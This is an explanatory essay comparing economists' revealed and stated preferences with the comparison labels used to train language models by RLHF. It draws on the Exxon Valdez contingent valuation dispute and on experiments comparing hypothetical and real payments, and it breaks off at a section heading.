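# Stated and revealed preferences, and what human comparison labels show

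## Choices, statements and comparison labels

Economists learn what people want mainly by watching what they choose or by asking them. They infer a revealed preference from a choice with real consequences for the chooser, such as a purchase. They infer a stated preference from what a person says they want or would choose, usually in a survey. The two can differ, sometimes by a lot, and economists have argued for decades about how far to trust stated preferences.

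Companies that build AI language models now collect large numbers of records that look like choices. A person reads two answers that a model has written to the same request and picks the better one. The record of that pick is a comparison label, and the person who supplies it, usually for pay, is a labeler. Developers use the labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the kind of output that people tend to pick. Researchers commonly call the labels "human preferences", but it is hard to tell whether they are revealed preferences, stated preferences or something else. The answer matters especially to anyone who wants to use the labels to draw conclusions about welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person.

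### What a purchase reveals

The idea of inferring preferences from purchases grew out of dissatisfaction with utility, the unobservable quantity of pleasure that the first modern theories of demand used to explain buying. *The Road to Rationalization*, Hands's history of consumer theory, describes how economists in the 1930s gave up quantities of pleasure and kept only rankings of better or worse. Paul Samuelson thought this change did not go far enough. In a 1938 paper in *Economica*, he pointed out that the objection to utility also applied to its replacement. If an economist cannot learn by introspection how much pleasure a good gives, many would say that she cannot learn that way at what rate a person would trade one good for another either. He proposed to start again by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*,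 2006) and working from what people buy at given prices.

If a shopper buys bundle A when she could have afforded bundle B, then A is "revealed preferred" to B. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires that if A is revealed preferred to B on one occasion, B is not revealed preferred to A on another. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) also traces this axiom to the 1938 paper.

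Zheng's lecture notes, *Revealed Preference* (2018), give prices at which a consumer of two goods, here called bread and cheese, breaks the axiom.

| Price of bread, price of cheese | Cost of A (10 bread, 1 cheese) | Cost of B (5 bread, 4 cheese) | Shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2, $2 | $22 | $18 | A |
| $1, $2 | $12 | $13 | B |

On the first occasion, the shopper spends $22 on A although B would have cost $18, so A is revealed preferred to B. On the second, she spends $13 on B although A would have cost $12, so no single ranking of the two bundles fits both purchases.

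A purchase shows which of two bundles a consumer prefers only if she could have afforded the one she rejected. Another set of teaching notes titled *Revealed Preference* includes an exercise in which a consumer buys one unit of the first good and two of the second at prices of $2 and $1, then two of the first and one of the second at prices of $1 and $2. She spends $4 each time, and each time the other bundle would have cost $5, so her choices are consistent but don't show which bundle she prefers. The notes offer two explanations for choices that are inconsistent: either the consumer failed to pick the best bundle she could afford, or something else about her situation changed that the observer did not see. Purchases alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

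In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), Samuelson recalled that the idea came to him while arguing with one of his teachers. He was excited that two observations of prices and quantities could be enough to refute the claim that a person was maximizing anything. Later economists extended the test to longer chains of choices, in which a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed that if a finite record of purchases passes a slightly relaxed version of the longer test, some utility function fits every purchase in it. Utility thus returned as a summary of consistent choices. Most economists did not follow Samuelson in defining preference as choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more common view in economics and psychology now is that a preference is a mental ranking and a choice is evidence of it.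 Critics such as Amartya Sen have emphasized how preferences and choices can differ.

The theory also had a practical purpose. Econlib's short biography, *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, describes his goal as being able to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off. Zheng illustrates the reasoning with two people in different towns. Ian pays $4 for a coffee and $6 for a sandwich, and he spends $24 a day on three coffees and two sandwiches. Jing pays 10 yuan for a coffee and 12 for a sandwich, and she spends 56 yuan a day on two coffees and three sandwiches. Ian's usual bundle would cost 54 yuan at Jing's prices. With her income he could buy it and have 2 yuan left over, so he would gain by trading places. Jing's bundle would cost $26 in Ian's town, more than the $24 he spends, so we can't tell whether she would gain too. Inferring Ian's welfare from his purchases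 is plausible because he chose the coffee, paid for it and drank it.

### One park, valued twice

Many things that people care about, such as a national park with free entry, have no price, so even revealed preferences for them take some work to infer. In 1947 the statistician Harold Hotelling suggested to the director of the US National Park Service that economists could treat the cost of getting to a park as its price. Visitors who live far away spend more time and money on each trip, and they come less often.

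In an invented example, three towns of equal size lie at different distances from the park. A round trip, counting fuel and time, costs $10 from the nearest town, $20 from the next and $30 from the farthest, and the residents make 800, 600 and 400 visits a year. Each extra $10 goes with 200 fewer visits, so on this pattern visits would stop at $50. If people in the three towns are otherwise alike, an entrance fee of $10 would cut the nearest town's visits to 600, the number the second town makes now. An analyst can repeat this calculation for each town and for higher fees to get a demand curve: 1,800 visits with free entry, 1,200 at a fee of $10, 600 at $20, 200 at $30 and none at $40. The area under that curve, $29,000 a year, is an estimate of the visitors' total willingness to pay, meaning the most they would give up on top of their travel costs to keep using the park.

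The alternative is a survey in which an interviewer describes the park to a sample of households and asks whether they would accept a tax increase to keep it from closing. The increase is $10 a year for some households and $20 or $50 for others. If 60 percent accept at $10 and 30 percent at $20, the analyst can draw a curve through those shares, much as she did with the visits, and use it to estimate willingness to pay. This method is called contingent valuation, and it later became the subject of a long dispute over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

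The two figures may differ, and a gap would not by itself show that people answered badly. Travel costs capture only the park's value to visitors, while a survey can also reach people who never go but would be sorry to see the forest felled. Travel-cost estimates also depend on assumptions about the value of an hour of driving and how to count a family that stopped at the park on the way to somewhere else. But each visitor gave up fuel and an afternoon, whereas a survey respondent who accepts a $20 tax has so far given up only a few minutes.

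Surveys can also separate the effects of product features that often occur together in market data. If a dealer sells only expensive, fast German cars and cheap, slow American ones, no amount of sales data will show whether buyers are paying for the speed or the badge. A researcher who writes descriptions of imaginary cars can vary one feature at a time, but respondents only say which car they would choose and don't have to buy it.

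### How a comparison label is made and used

Developers start RLHF with a language model that has already learned to continue text by training on a very large collection of writing. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) describes the next steps. Someone supplies a prompt, such as a request to explain to a child why the sky is blue, and the model produces two outputs, A and B. A labeler reads both and picks one, and the developer stores the pick as a single bit, 1 for A and 0 for B. The bit doesn't record how much better the labeler thought the chosen output was, or why.

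The next step is to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number, the score. The developer wants scores that predict the picks, and the usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two outputs, and P(A over B) is the probability that a labeler picks A. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Suppose labelers compare the two explanations of the sky many times and pick A 75 percent of the time. Setting P(A over B) to 0.75 gives exp(−(r_A − r_B)) = 1/3, so the gap between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.10. If they picked A 90 percent of the time, the gap would be ln 9, or about 2.20. Only the gap has meaning, because scores of 1.10 and 0 give the same prediction as scores of 101.10 and 100.

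Training finds such scores by penalizing bad predictions. If the reward model gives A a probability of 0.75 and the labeler picks A, the penalty is −ln 0.75, about 0.29. If she picks B, it is −ln 0.25, about 1.39. Over many labels, the total penalty is lowest when the predicted rates match how often people picked each option. In practice a pair may get only one label, so the reward model must estimate these rates from what similar pairs have in common.

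In the last step, the developer trains the language model further, without labelers. The language model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for drifting too far from the original model. Dumoulin and colleagues cite a result of Korbak and colleagues which implies that ideal training would multiply the original odds of producing A rather than B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). For the two explanations of the sky, whose scores differ by ln 3, this factor is 3 when β is 1, 9 when β is 0.5, and about 59,000 (3 to the tenth power) when β is 0.1. When β is small, a three-to-one majority among labelers can therefore lead the finished model to produce the preferred explanation almost every time.

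Developers often repeat this process several times, collecting new labels on the improved model's outputs. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices, but they still rely on an assumption about how those choices relate to the quality of the outputs.

### The same formula for purchases and surveys

The Bradley-Terry formula is the two-option case of the logit model, economists' standard tool for modelling choices between distinct alternatives. They have used the logit model with both revealed and stated preferences. Daniel McFadden fitted choice models to trips that travellers had already made and used them to forecast demand for the Bay Area Rapid Transit system in California before it opened. Researchers in transport and marketing, including Jordan Louviere and David Hensher, built similar models from surveys in which people chose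 between hypothetical products or journeys.

The arithmetic is the same for choices, statements and comparison labels. The gap between the fitted scores is 1.10 whether 75 percent of commuters take the train rather than the bus, 75 percent of survey respondents say they would take a train that nobody has built, or 75 percent of labelers prefer one explanation of the sky. An analyst who received only the picks and the fitted scores could not tell which of the three groups they came from. The weak axiom would not help her much, because it tests consistency, and a careful survey respondent or labeler can be as consistent as any shopper. Hands sums up the core idea of revealed preference as a person's choosing A when B is available. A labeler with two answers on her screen fits that description almost word for word, but unlike a shopper, she does not take home what she chooses.

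Dumoulin and colleagues prove that if a labeler picks according to the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model with enough data will recover her "implicit preference distribution", the relative weight she gives to each possible output. They say that whether people pick this way is an empirical question, and they warn that the method could have trouble with labelers whose views differ. If one output is picked over another 75 percent of the time, for example, that might come from one labeler who wavers or from four who disagree. Even where the theorem holds, it covers only which outputs the labeler picks, and leaves open whether she picked what she would like to read herself, what she thought a stranger would like, or what her instructions told her to prefer.

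Differences in purpose may help explain why few people asked what comparison labels show. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts two research cultures. Economists mostly try to work out what people's objectives are, and treat the best course of action as following from them. Reinforcement learning engineers typically take the objective as given and ask how to act on it. In RLHF, developers infer the objective from data about people, as economists would, but they want it mainly as a score to train against. A score can work well for training even if it is poor evidence of what anyone wants.

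### Four questions to ask of any case

The formula doesn't show the differences, so they have to come from the circumstances in which people made their picks. Four questions are enough to find most of them, and they apply to purchases and survey answers as well as to labels.

1. Who chooses, and who receives the result? Ian drinks his own coffee. A labeler usually judges an answer that somebody else will read, and her pick may be a guess about that reader's wishes.

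2. Does the answer change anything the chooser cares about? A purchase moves money and goods at once. A survey answer might sway a decision about the park or might vanish into a filing cabinet, and economists call a question consequential when the respondent thinks that the answer may affect an outcome she cares about. A label does help to change a model, but as one of a great many, and the labeler may never use it.

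3. What does the format or the pay reward? Economists call a question format incentive compatible when answering truthfully serves the respondent best. A park lover who expects no bill has a reason to name a high figure, and one who expects a bill for exactly the amount she names has a reason to name a low one. A labeler on a flat rate per comparison earns more by working fast. If her employer checks her picks against those of her colleagues, it pays her to guess what they will say.

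4. What outside check exists? The park's managers could introduce a $10 fee and count the visitors, and once the trains were running anyone could compare McFadden's forecast with the number of passengers. For a label the nearest equivalent might be whether the model's users choose the same answer for themselves, or whether they keep coming back, or whether the answer did them any good. Those are three different checks, and a label could pass one and fail another.

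## The Exxon Valdez survey and the dispute over contingent valuation

Shortly after midnight on March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The oil spread along more than 1,000 miles of shoreline and killed an estimated 75,000 to 150,000 seabirds. The State of Alaska sued Exxon over the harm to natural resources, and the state's lawyers needed to put a price on that harm.

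Economists could use market data to value part of the loss. A fishing crew's loss is roughly the catch it missed times the price of fish, minus the costs it saved. A motel owner can compare a bad season's takings with a normal season's. Economists can value lost boating and fishing trips from travel costs, as they would for a national park. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, cites an estimate of only about $4 million for the recreation lost in the Sound. Richard Carson, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, had helped lead a survey for Alaska that estimated the public's loss at $2.8 billion.

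### Why purchases could not price the coast

Nearly all of the difference between those two figures is passive use value, which is what people would give up to protect a place they don't visit. A woman in Ohio who is upset about dead otters in Alaska buys the same groceries and takes the same holidays as before. She makes no trip whose cost an economist could count and owns no house near the Sound whose price might fall. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, found "neither obvious nor even subtle behavioral trails" that could reveal a value like hers.

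She might give money to a conservation charity, but her donation would be a poor measure of how much she cares. A clean coast benefits everyone, whoever pays for it, so she could care a great deal and still leave the giving to others. An economist who looked only at what people buy would have to put her loss at zero.

In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled, in *Ohio v. Department of the Interior*, that governments could recover passive use losses from polluters. It also rejected a federal rule that had ranked contingent valuation last among the methods for measuring damage. Alaska could therefore claim for a loss that only a survey could measure, but it had few earlier surveys to follow. *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation* (Desvousges et al., 2010) reports that only two nationally prominent studies had used the method to value changes in water quality by then, and neither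 dealt with a major oil spill at sea.

### What Alaska asked

Carson and Robert Mitchell led a team of economists and survey researchers who spent 18 months on the questionnaire and tested it in focus groups and four pilot surveys. Starting in January 1991, professional interviewers visited a random sample of American homes and completed 1,043 interviews, a response rate of 75 percent. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (1992) point out in *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* that, by chance, the sample included no Alaskan households. That left out most of the people who used the Sound, so the answers reflect passive use almost entirely.

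In principle the team should have asked how much money people would accept for putting up with the spill, because the public already had a right to the unspoiled coast. But respondents tend to find that question implausible, since they don't think of a coastline as theirs to sell. The team instead asked what people would pay, and expected this to give a lower figure.

The interviewers described a way to prevent another spill, since nobody could pay to undo the first. For almost half of a 40-minute interview, they showed maps and photographs and explained what the oil had done. They mentioned that no bird species faced extinction and that scientists expected bird populations to recover within five years. They then said that an equally harmful spill would probably happen within ten years, before double-hulled tankers had replaced the old ones. Two Coast Guard ships could escort each tanker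 through the Sound, keep it away from the rocks and, if it leaked, surround the oil with a floating barrier. Oil companies would pay part of the cost through a special tax, and each household would pay a one-time addition to its federal taxes.

Just before the vote, the interviewer tried to make refusing feel acceptable by reading out some reasons other people had given for voting no, such as having more important uses for the money. She then named a cost to the household and asked, "would you vote for the program or against it?" Each respondent heard a cost of $10, $30, $60 or $120, chosen at random. Anyone who voted yes got a second vote at a higher cost, and anyone who voted no or wasn't sure got one at a lower cost.

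On the first vote, 67 percent supported the program at $10, 52 percent at $30, 51 percent at $60 and 34 percent at $120. Carson and colleagues used both votes to estimate that the median household would pay $31. They multiplied this by roughly 90 million English-speaking households to get the total of $2.8 billion.

The choice of the median matters a lot. The votes show only a range for what each household would pay. For example, a household that accepts $30 and refuses $60 would pay something in between. In *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) estimated how many households fell in each range. They then calculated the lowest mean that fits the votes by assuming that every household would pay only the bottom of its range.

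| Most the household would pay | Share of households | Contribution to the lowest possible mean |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $5 | 28.6% | $0.00 |
| $5 to $10 | 2.9% | $0.15 |
| $10 to $30 | 15.0% | $1.50 |
| $30 to $60 | 15.7% | $4.71 |
| $60 to $120 | 15.7% | $9.42 |
| $120 to $250 | 13.2% | $15.84 |
| More than $250 | 8.8% | $22.00 |

The contributions add up to about $53.60, which is the lowest possible mean. The 9 percent of households in the last row account for two fifths of it, and the votes don't show how much more than $250 they would pay. Two versions of a standard curve, fitted to the same votes, gave means of $79 and $97. The team preferred the median because it hardly depends on the households willing to pay the most. But a national loss is a sum over all households, so the mean is the natural figure to multiply by their number. Even the lowest possible mean would raise the total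 to almost $4.9 billion.

The order of the prices also affected the votes. When interviewers opened with $60, 51 percent voted for the program, but when they opened with $30 and then raised the cost to $60, only 26 percent accepted both. People were assigned to the two groups at random, so the sequence must account for most of this gap. Carson and colleagues suggest that some people who had accepted $30 thought the government would waste the extra money. The researchers knew that only the first vote was incentive compatible, and they accepted some downward bias from the second in exchange for a more precise estimate. Even so, people's answers at $60 clearly depended on more than how much they valued the escort ships.

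### The same payment for a hundred times as many birds

The critics' most damaging evidence was that people often offer to pay about the same for very different amounts of a good. In a 1986 study, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman found that people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up the lakes in one region. He called the problem embedding, because the value people put on one region's lakes seems to depend on whether they consider those lakes alone or as part of something larger. In 1992 Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch suggested that this happens because a respondent who agrees to pay for clean lakes is making a "purchase of moral satisfaction", and a few lakes can provide about as much satisfaction as many.

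In a study funded by Exxon, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people in shopping malls what they would pay to keep migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. They told some people that the measure would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000. On average, people offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save the larger numbers.

If people make these offers for moral satisfaction, the offers are a poor guide to damages. An oil spill does not take away the good feeling people get from helping, so a polluter shouldn't have to pay for it. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also noticed that answers to open-ended questions about payment look like charitable giving. Many people offer nothing, and most of the rest offer a sum large enough to notice. On this view, the answers show approval of a cause, and the dollar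 amounts mean little.

Defenders of the method replied that the bird study was badly designed. Its respondents were also told that 2,000 birds were "much less than 1%" of the population, 20,000 were "less than 1%" and 200,000 were "about 2%". Carson argues that many professional ecologists would have treated the three cases alike. He adds that when Michael Hanemann repeated the study in a similar setting with losses of 1% and 10% of the population, respondents offered significantly more to prevent the larger loss. The percentages weaken the original result but don't fully explain it, since 2% is still many times "much less than 1%".

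Another reply was that the first birds saved may matter more than later ones. That could explain why offers rise slowly, but it is harder to see why someone would pay a substantial sum for the first 2,000 birds and nothing for the next 198,000.

The two sides set out their cases in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 1994. Diamond and Hausman wanted surveys to pass tests of internal consistency, and wrote that "when these tests have been done, contingent valuation comes up short". They complained that supporters blamed the failures on poor surveys but had not run the same tests on their own surveys. Hanemann (1994), who had worked on the Alaska study, argued for the method in *Valuing the Environment through Contingent Valuation* and stressed careful survey design.

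### Who paid for the research

Alaska paid for the survey that supported its claim. Exxon and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, commissioned the consulting firm Cambridge Economics to test whether such surveys were reliable. The firm's results came out at a public meeting in Washington in April 1992, and Hausman edited the conference volume. Carson describes this research as Exxon's preparation for the Alaska case, but the magazine *Choices* (1993) reported that the companies commissioned it after Exxon had settled, when they still had an interest in how regulators would price future spills.

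The federal government sponsored its own research for the case and never released the results. It later paid for several of the studies that supporters cite. In his 2012 essay, Carson disclosed three decades of contingent valuation work for government bodies, including damage assessments. Funding from either side probably affected which surveys researchers ran and which tests they applied, though it doesn't make a result wrong. The design of each study therefore deserves more attention than the number of studies on each side.

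### The NOAA panel

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write rules for assessing damage from future oil spills, so in 1992 it asked a panel of five economists and a survey researcher whether contingent valuation could measure passive use losses. Two of the economists, the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, chaired the panel.

The panel took the critics seriously. Arrow and colleagues thought it very unlikely that an average household would really pay $50, or even $5, to prevent each of the many kinds of environmental damage a survey might describe, because the payments could add up to a large part of its income. They noted early experiments in which people said they would pay more than they did when asked for cash. They also explained that, because nobody can check a stated passive use value against behavior, a court should at least expect consistent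 answers before relying on them.

Even so, the panel concluded that good surveys could be "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". It set strict conditions:

- Researchers should interview a random sample, preferably face to face, and describe the program accurately.
- They should ask what people would pay to prevent damage rather than what they would accept as compensation.
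- They should put the question as a vote on a specific cost, because an open question lets a respondent make a point by naming a huge sum.
- Before the vote, they should remind people of similar places that are undamaged and of other things that the money could buy.
- They should offer an option not to vote, and ask people to explain their choice.
- When two designs seem equally good, they should use the one that gives the lower value.

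The panel would call a survey unreliable if many people refused to answer, misunderstood the task or didn't believe that the environment would recover as described. The same applied if respondents couldn't explain their votes by the program's cost or value, or if their answers showed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult". The last condition became known as the scope test, in which researchers offer one group a larger benefit than another and check whether that group will pay more.

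Carson's team had already done most of what these rules require in their Alaska work. But their survey did not include a scope test, and the panel thought they had not checked well enough whether respondents believed what they were told about nature's recovery.

### Surveys that passed

In 1993 a second survey firm gave the Alaska questionnaire to new households, partly to answer questions that the panel had raised. The lowest possible mean willingness to pay was $52.81, compared with $52.80 in 1991. Some respondents in the new survey voted on paper and put the ballot in a sealed box to hide it from the interviewer. Others had an explicit option not to vote, and a third group had both. *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?* (Carson, Hanemann and colleagues, 1996) reports a significant difference in votes in only one of 16 comparisons. People were apparently not saying yes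 just to please the interviewer. The similar result in 1993 also makes it hard to dismiss the answers as random, although a habit of paying for moral satisfaction could produce equally stable answers.

The same article reports a scope test, funded by NOAA, about the seabed off Los Angeles, where the pesticide DDT and industrial chemicals called PCBs were harming the reproduction of local wildlife. One group of 1,857 Californians voted on a plan to help bald eagles, peregrine falcons and two kinds of fish. The plan would end the problem in 5 years instead of the 50 it would take naturally. A separate group of 953 voted on a plan to help only the two kinds of fish, which would recover in 15 years without help.

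Support for the larger plan was higher at every price. At $10, for example, 56 percent of the group offered the larger plan voted for it, compared with 36 percent of the group offered the smaller one. The lowest possible means were $63 for the larger plan and $34 for the smaller. Each group knew of only one plan, so respondents could not have produced this gap by trying to look consistent. Carson also counts 30 earlier comparisons in which respondents passed a scope test. These results rule out the strongest form of the critics' claim, that such surveys can never detect the size of a benefit.

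A scope test is not very demanding, though, because it requires people to pay more for the larger good but cannot show how much more they should pay. The larger Californian plan covered twice as many species, saved 45 years instead of 10, and included the bald eagle, America's national bird. Nobody knows whether it should have been worth twice as much as the smaller plan or ten times as much. A respondent who was paying for moral satisfaction might also get more of it from eagles than from fish.

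The same difficulty came up after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Richard Bishop and colleagues, including Carson, surveyed a national sample for the government's damage assessment and published the results in *Science* in 2017. One group voted on a program to prevent a limited set of injuries from a future spill. Another voted on a program that would also prevent other injuries, including those to dolphins and deep-water corals. The estimated values were $136 and $153 per household, and the larger figure implies a national total of at least $17.2 billion. The survey passed its scope test, but preventing the additional injuries raised the estimate by only $17 per household.

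### Hausman, Carson and the adding-up test

Hausman and Carson renewed the argument in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2012. Hausman titled his essay "Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless". He wrote that he had been more optimistic than Diamond twenty years earlier but had since come to agree with him. He thought that embedding and scope were probably the hardest problems to solve, and that respondents were often "inventing their answers on the fly". He wanted policymakers to give the surveys "zero weight" until researchers solved these problems. Policymakers could instead, he thought, rely on Congress or on experts' estimates of the cost of restoring the environment.

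Carson's main reply was that if nothing else can measure passive use, ignoring the surveys means treating it as worthless, which he thought was unlikely ever to be right. He also argued that many of the supposed oddities in survey answers appear in markets too. For example, people demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it, both in real trades and in surveys. *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013), another reply to Hausman, was more cautious. It presented the debate as unsettled and argued only that dismissing the method was unwarranted.

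Much of the disagreement concerns the adding-up test, a stricter test that Diamond and Hausman had already called for in 1994. Suppose one group would pay $50 to clean up two lakes, and a second group would pay $40 to clean up just the first. A third group imagines that the first lake is already clean and that it has paid the $40, then says how much more it would pay to clean up the second. If the answers are consistent, the third group should say $10. If it says $35, the two cleanups are valued at $75 separately but only $50 together. The test lets people value the second lake less than the first, so it avoids the scope test's main weakness.

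Carson objects that it is strange for a survey to ask the third group to imagine both owning something and having paid for it. Carson's other objection is that people also fail the test with ordinary goods. When Ian Bateman and colleagues ran it with students in 1997, using coffee and pizza, the parts did not add up to the whole. This suggests that the problem is in how people choose, rather than in surveys in particular. Even so, if the parts add up to more than the whole, lawyers could raise the bill for a spill by valuing each bay separately.

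*A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) raises doubts about the statistics as well. It reanalyzed 120 data sets from 51 studies that used a single yes/no question. Six ways of estimating willingness to pay all gave between $18 and $21 on a tidy textbook example. In the real data, however, 22 percent of the comparisons between one price and the next did not show support falling as it should when the price rose. On average, 23 percent of people still said yes at the highest price, which leaves the upper end of willingness to pay unknown, as it was in Alaska. One common formula gave a negative willingness to pay for 18 percent of the data sets.

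The choice of formula also affected whether respondents seemed consistent. The researchers found 52 comparisons in which one group should clearly have offered more than another, for instance because it would get a larger benefit. The lowest-possible-mean method used in the table above showed a difference significant at the 10 percent level in 60 percent of them, while a popular curve-fitting method did so in only 37 percent. Whitehead and colleagues warn against reading this as a verdict on contingent valuation itself. They found that larger samples reduced the problem, so a scope test from a small survey deserves less trust, whichever side it favors. The Californian test had 2,810 respondents, against an average of 433 per data set here, and it gave the same result under every method tried.

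### The four questions, applied to the spill

Respondents to the Alaska survey would have paid the tax themselves and received some of the benefit, if only the knowledge that the Sound was safe. In that respect they were closer to shoppers than labelers are. But they were also voting on a tax for every other household and on protecting a coast where other people live. Some yes votes may have expressed what respondents thought the country ought to do, and the $31 figure gives no way to separate that from what the program was worth to them.

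The respondent was less sure whether her answer would change anything. The interviewer said that the survey was meant to find out whether the program was worth anything to her household, and didn't mention a lawsuit. When asked to guess who was behind the survey, 42 percent of respondents named Exxon or the oil companies and 23 percent the government. Nobody ever collected the tax, but the survey may have had large effects. Alaska shared the results with Exxon, which settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion, in addition to spending more than $2 billion on cleanup and restoration. It is hard to tell how much the survey contributed to that settlement. The Coast Guard also introduced an escort program much like the hypothetical one in the survey, and in 1992 an escort ship pushed away a tanker that was about 100 feet from the rocks. Respondents couldn't have foreseen any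 of this, and their reasons for answering carefully depended on what they believed at the time.

In a single vote on a compulsory tax, a respondent has reason to vote honestly if she thinks her vote might count. She does best to vote yes if she would rather have the escort ships than the $30, and no otherwise. If she thinks the vote will have no effect, she has no reason to lie, but no reason to think hard either. Some people also used the vote to express a view about who should pay. About 18 percent of respondents volunteered that Exxon or the oil companies should pay, and they were much less willing to pay themselves, though they may have cared about the Sound as much as anyone. When Carson and colleagues adjusted for these protests, their estimate of median willingness to pay rose from $30 to $37.

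Researchers have been able to check survey answers against behavior only for places that people use, by comparing the answers with travel costs or house prices. Carson reports that across 616 such comparisons from 83 studies, the survey figure averaged 0.89 times the figure from behavior. He also warns that published comparisons tend to show either close agreement or a very large gap, so either side can find examples that support it. Close agreement about a fishing lake is some reason to trust a survey about Prince William Sound, but people who fish know the lake and what a day there costs them. Most respondents to Alaska's survey had never seen the Sound, and no one has found a way to check their answers against their behavior.

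## Experiments that compare hypothetical and real payments

Researchers can compare hypothetical and real payments for a bag of coffee or a $10 donation, which they couldn't do for protecting Prince William Sound because nobody could bill American households for it and count how many paid. They ask one group what they would pay for something and ask a similar group to pay for it with real money. If the first group names $14 on average and the second pays $10, the ratio of hypothetical to real payments is 1.4. Economists call the gap hypothetical bias, and a ratio of 1 means there is none.

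An experiment with real payments is a stricter check on survey answers than travel costs or house prices are, because researchers can observe what people pay instead of estimating what they would pay.

Experiments with real payments need rules that give people no reason to misstate what something is worth to them. For an item that one person can take home, researchers often hold a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who offers less than the item is worth to her risks losing it and can't lower the price she pays. For a public good, researchers can hold a vote that binds everyone in the room.

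### A $10 vote in Georgia

*Valuing Environmental Damages with Stated Preference Methods* (Cummings and Osborne, 1996) describes more than 70 sessions of such votes. Participants first spent up to an hour trading in an experimental market, where they earned real money on top of a $10 participation fee. The researchers hoped that people who had worked for their spending money would treat it as their own. The experimenter then described a cause, which in some sessions was the Georgia chapter of the Nature Conservancy, a charity that buys land to protect rare plants and animals.

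Participants voted by secret ballot on whether everyone in the room should give $10. If more than half voted yes, the experimenter collected $10 from each person, including those who had voted no, and a participant mailed the check. Otherwise nobody paid.

Other groups heard almost the same words, but phrased as a hypothetical. The experimenter asked them to suppose they were holding such a vote, in which they would all pay $10 if it passed, and to answer as if the money were real.

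Some of the hypothetical groups also heard a warning, about five minutes long, just before they voted. Economists call it "cheap talk", a term for discussion that commits nobody to anything. The experimenter said that people vote differently when no money is at stake, and that in earlier groups 45 percent had voted yes when payment was hypothetical and 27 percent when it was real. His explanation was that when a good cause costs nothing, a yes vote means that "we are basically good people" who want good things to happen, but when the money is real, people remember that they could spend it on groceries or a movie. He then asked participants to imagine reaching into their pockets for $10 and to vote as they would if they really had to pay.

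Cummings and Osborne tried four causes, with these shares of yes votes:

| Cause | Hypothetical | Real | Hypothetical, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting land in Georgia | 49 of 115 (43%) | 18 of 71 (25%) | 20 of 74 (27%) |
| A guide to polluted wells in Albuquerque | 98 of 211 (46%) | 54 of 182 (30%) | 29 of 84 (35%) |
| Saving rainforest in Costa Rica | 43 of 63 (68%) | 44 of 90 (49%) | 16 of 33 (48%) |
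| A walking and cycling path in Atlanta | 21 of 97 (22%) | 12 of 49 (24%) | Not tried |

For three of the causes, support was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when nobody had to pay. With the warning, support fell close to the level in the real votes. Votes on the path showed no hypothetical bias, and Cummings and Osborne could not explain why. The path was the only local cause, but they had no good reason to think that this was the explanation.

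The real votes might have understated support, rather than the hypothetical votes overstating it. A participant who wanted the land protected could vote no and hope that donors outside the room would pay for it. The researchers held some votes on the Albuquerque guide under rules meant to remove this incentive, and in an early sample of 109 votes the gap was still 16 points, so hoping that others will pay is unlikely to explain much of it.

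It is less certain that the warning removed the bias. For the Georgia land, the warned group's support was 1.7 points above the real vote, but the groups were so small that the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference runs from about −13 to +16 points. Most of the original 17-point bias could therefore have remained. In the Albuquerque votes, the average age was about 35 in the two groups without a warning and 22 in the warned group. Cummings and Osborne say their conclusions are supported by statistical models that adjust for participants' backgrounds, but a comparison of groups of the same age would have been more convincing.

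A warned participant might also vote no because she has just heard that too many people vote yes. The researchers tried a version of the script without the percentages, and 34 percent of the people who heard it voted for the Albuquerque guide, about the same as with the full script. But this version still told participants that too many people vote yes when the vote is hypothetical, so they could have been following that hint.

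The researchers also tested whether people could learn from experience. Participants voted hypothetically on one cause, then voted on it for real money, then voted hypothetically on a different cause. In that last vote, 28 percent supported the Georgia land and 22 percent the Albuquerque guide. Both figures were statistically indistinguishable from the real votes, although nobody had told these participants that hypothetical support tends to be too high. This is some evidence that people can correct themselves after experiencing a real vote.

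The warning became popular after Cummings and Laura Taylor published it in the *American Economic Review*, in *Unbiased Value Estimates for Environmental Goods* (1999).

### The average ratio and the typical ratio

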